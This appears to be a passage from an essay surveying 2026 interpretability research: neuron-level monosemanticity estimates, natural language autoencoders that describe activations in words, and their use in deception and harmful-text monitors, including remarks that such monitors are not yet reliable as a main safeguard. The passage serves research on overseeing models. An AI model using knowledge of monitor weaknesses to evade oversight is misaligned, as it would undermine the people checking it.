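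Cammarata's 2026 estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is very different. About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata says the figures are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

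thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but points out that the rise from 1.7% in the 2023 project to 90% does not compare like with like. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports a stronger objection from Neel Nanda, who thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and finds that several of its examples still look mixed. Hindustan Times illustrates Nanda's doubt about getting a complete picture with a neuron for pointed objects, which might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Hewitt's experiment with two added vectors raised the same doubt about directions.

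In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and regards it as orderly growth rather than arbitrary mixing. But a chain of associations like this can lead a unit to respond to inputs with no wording in common, without the unit representing any property they all share. A feature that responds to crashes, typos and exit codes could have developed in a similar way.

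Neurons show a similar kind of splitting. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the large versions had neurons for specific cars. The breadth of a neuron's category therefore depends on the model, not on a researcher's choice of dictionary, so a single neuron for all code errors would be a fact about the model.

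Two Anthropic studies from November 2026, by Shone and Dunlap, help reconcile the old results with the new ones. Most earlier work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it, not by what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem to mix computing with religion, but its output is the same in both cases. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

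A neuron can therefore be simple without being abstract. "John" is about as lexical as a meaning can be, and the fact that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once shows how pure they are, not how widely they generalize. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts. If code errors work like facts, Sonnet might have separate neurons for undefined names, mismatched types and failed imports instead of a single neuron for all errors. The code-error feature would then summarize the group. That summary could be accurate and useful, but researchers would be wrong to call it one of the model's basic parts.

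Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. These findings and Arora and colleagues' result on sparsity weaken the case for training a dictionary, but they don't weaken the tests of what individual features respond to.

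### Activations put into words

Natural language autoencoders do without a fixed list of units altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$ of it in ordinary language. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the following error small:

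$$\|\mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The better the description, the more of the vector the reconstructor can recover. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

This error doesn't measure whether the description is true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. The descriptions became more informative during training, but they still contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty may mention a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

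Using a verbalizer to describe internal states in words avoids the problems of splitting and absorption, because errors don't have to be assigned to one feature or eleven in a dictionary. A description can mention an error in general, a memory bug or both. But researchers lose a fixed unit to test across inputs. The verbalizer might use "conflict" for two quite different internal states, or describe the same state as "conflict" once and "hesitation" the next time.

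Researchers can still test for a property by counting how often the descriptions mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for five conversations in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly switched from English to another language. The descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model wrote anything in it. Counting mentions in minimal pairs could likewise show whether the descriptions mention concealment when someone hides something but not when a baker shares the secret of good bread.

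A positive result would have another weakness, because the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. If the vector encoded only that a character had left home in an old uniform so that her parents would not find out about her job, the verbalizer could infer that she was concealing something and include that in its description. The idea of concealment would then come from the verbalizer rather than the model under study. Probes have a milder form of this problem, since a complicated probe can also compute a property that the model has not represented.

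Editing a description provides some causal evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When the edit was strong enough, the model switched to rhyming with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description had therefore captured something the model was using, though a planned rhyme is a word, not an abstract property.

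On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities, partly because of such tools. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team will now focus on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

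A deception monitor doesn't need deception to be a single unit of the model, as long as it catches all forms of deception. Claiming that one feature represents deception in general requires more evidence. The feature must cover the same range of cases in other dictionaries, and no narrower feature can stop it from firing on some kinds of lies.
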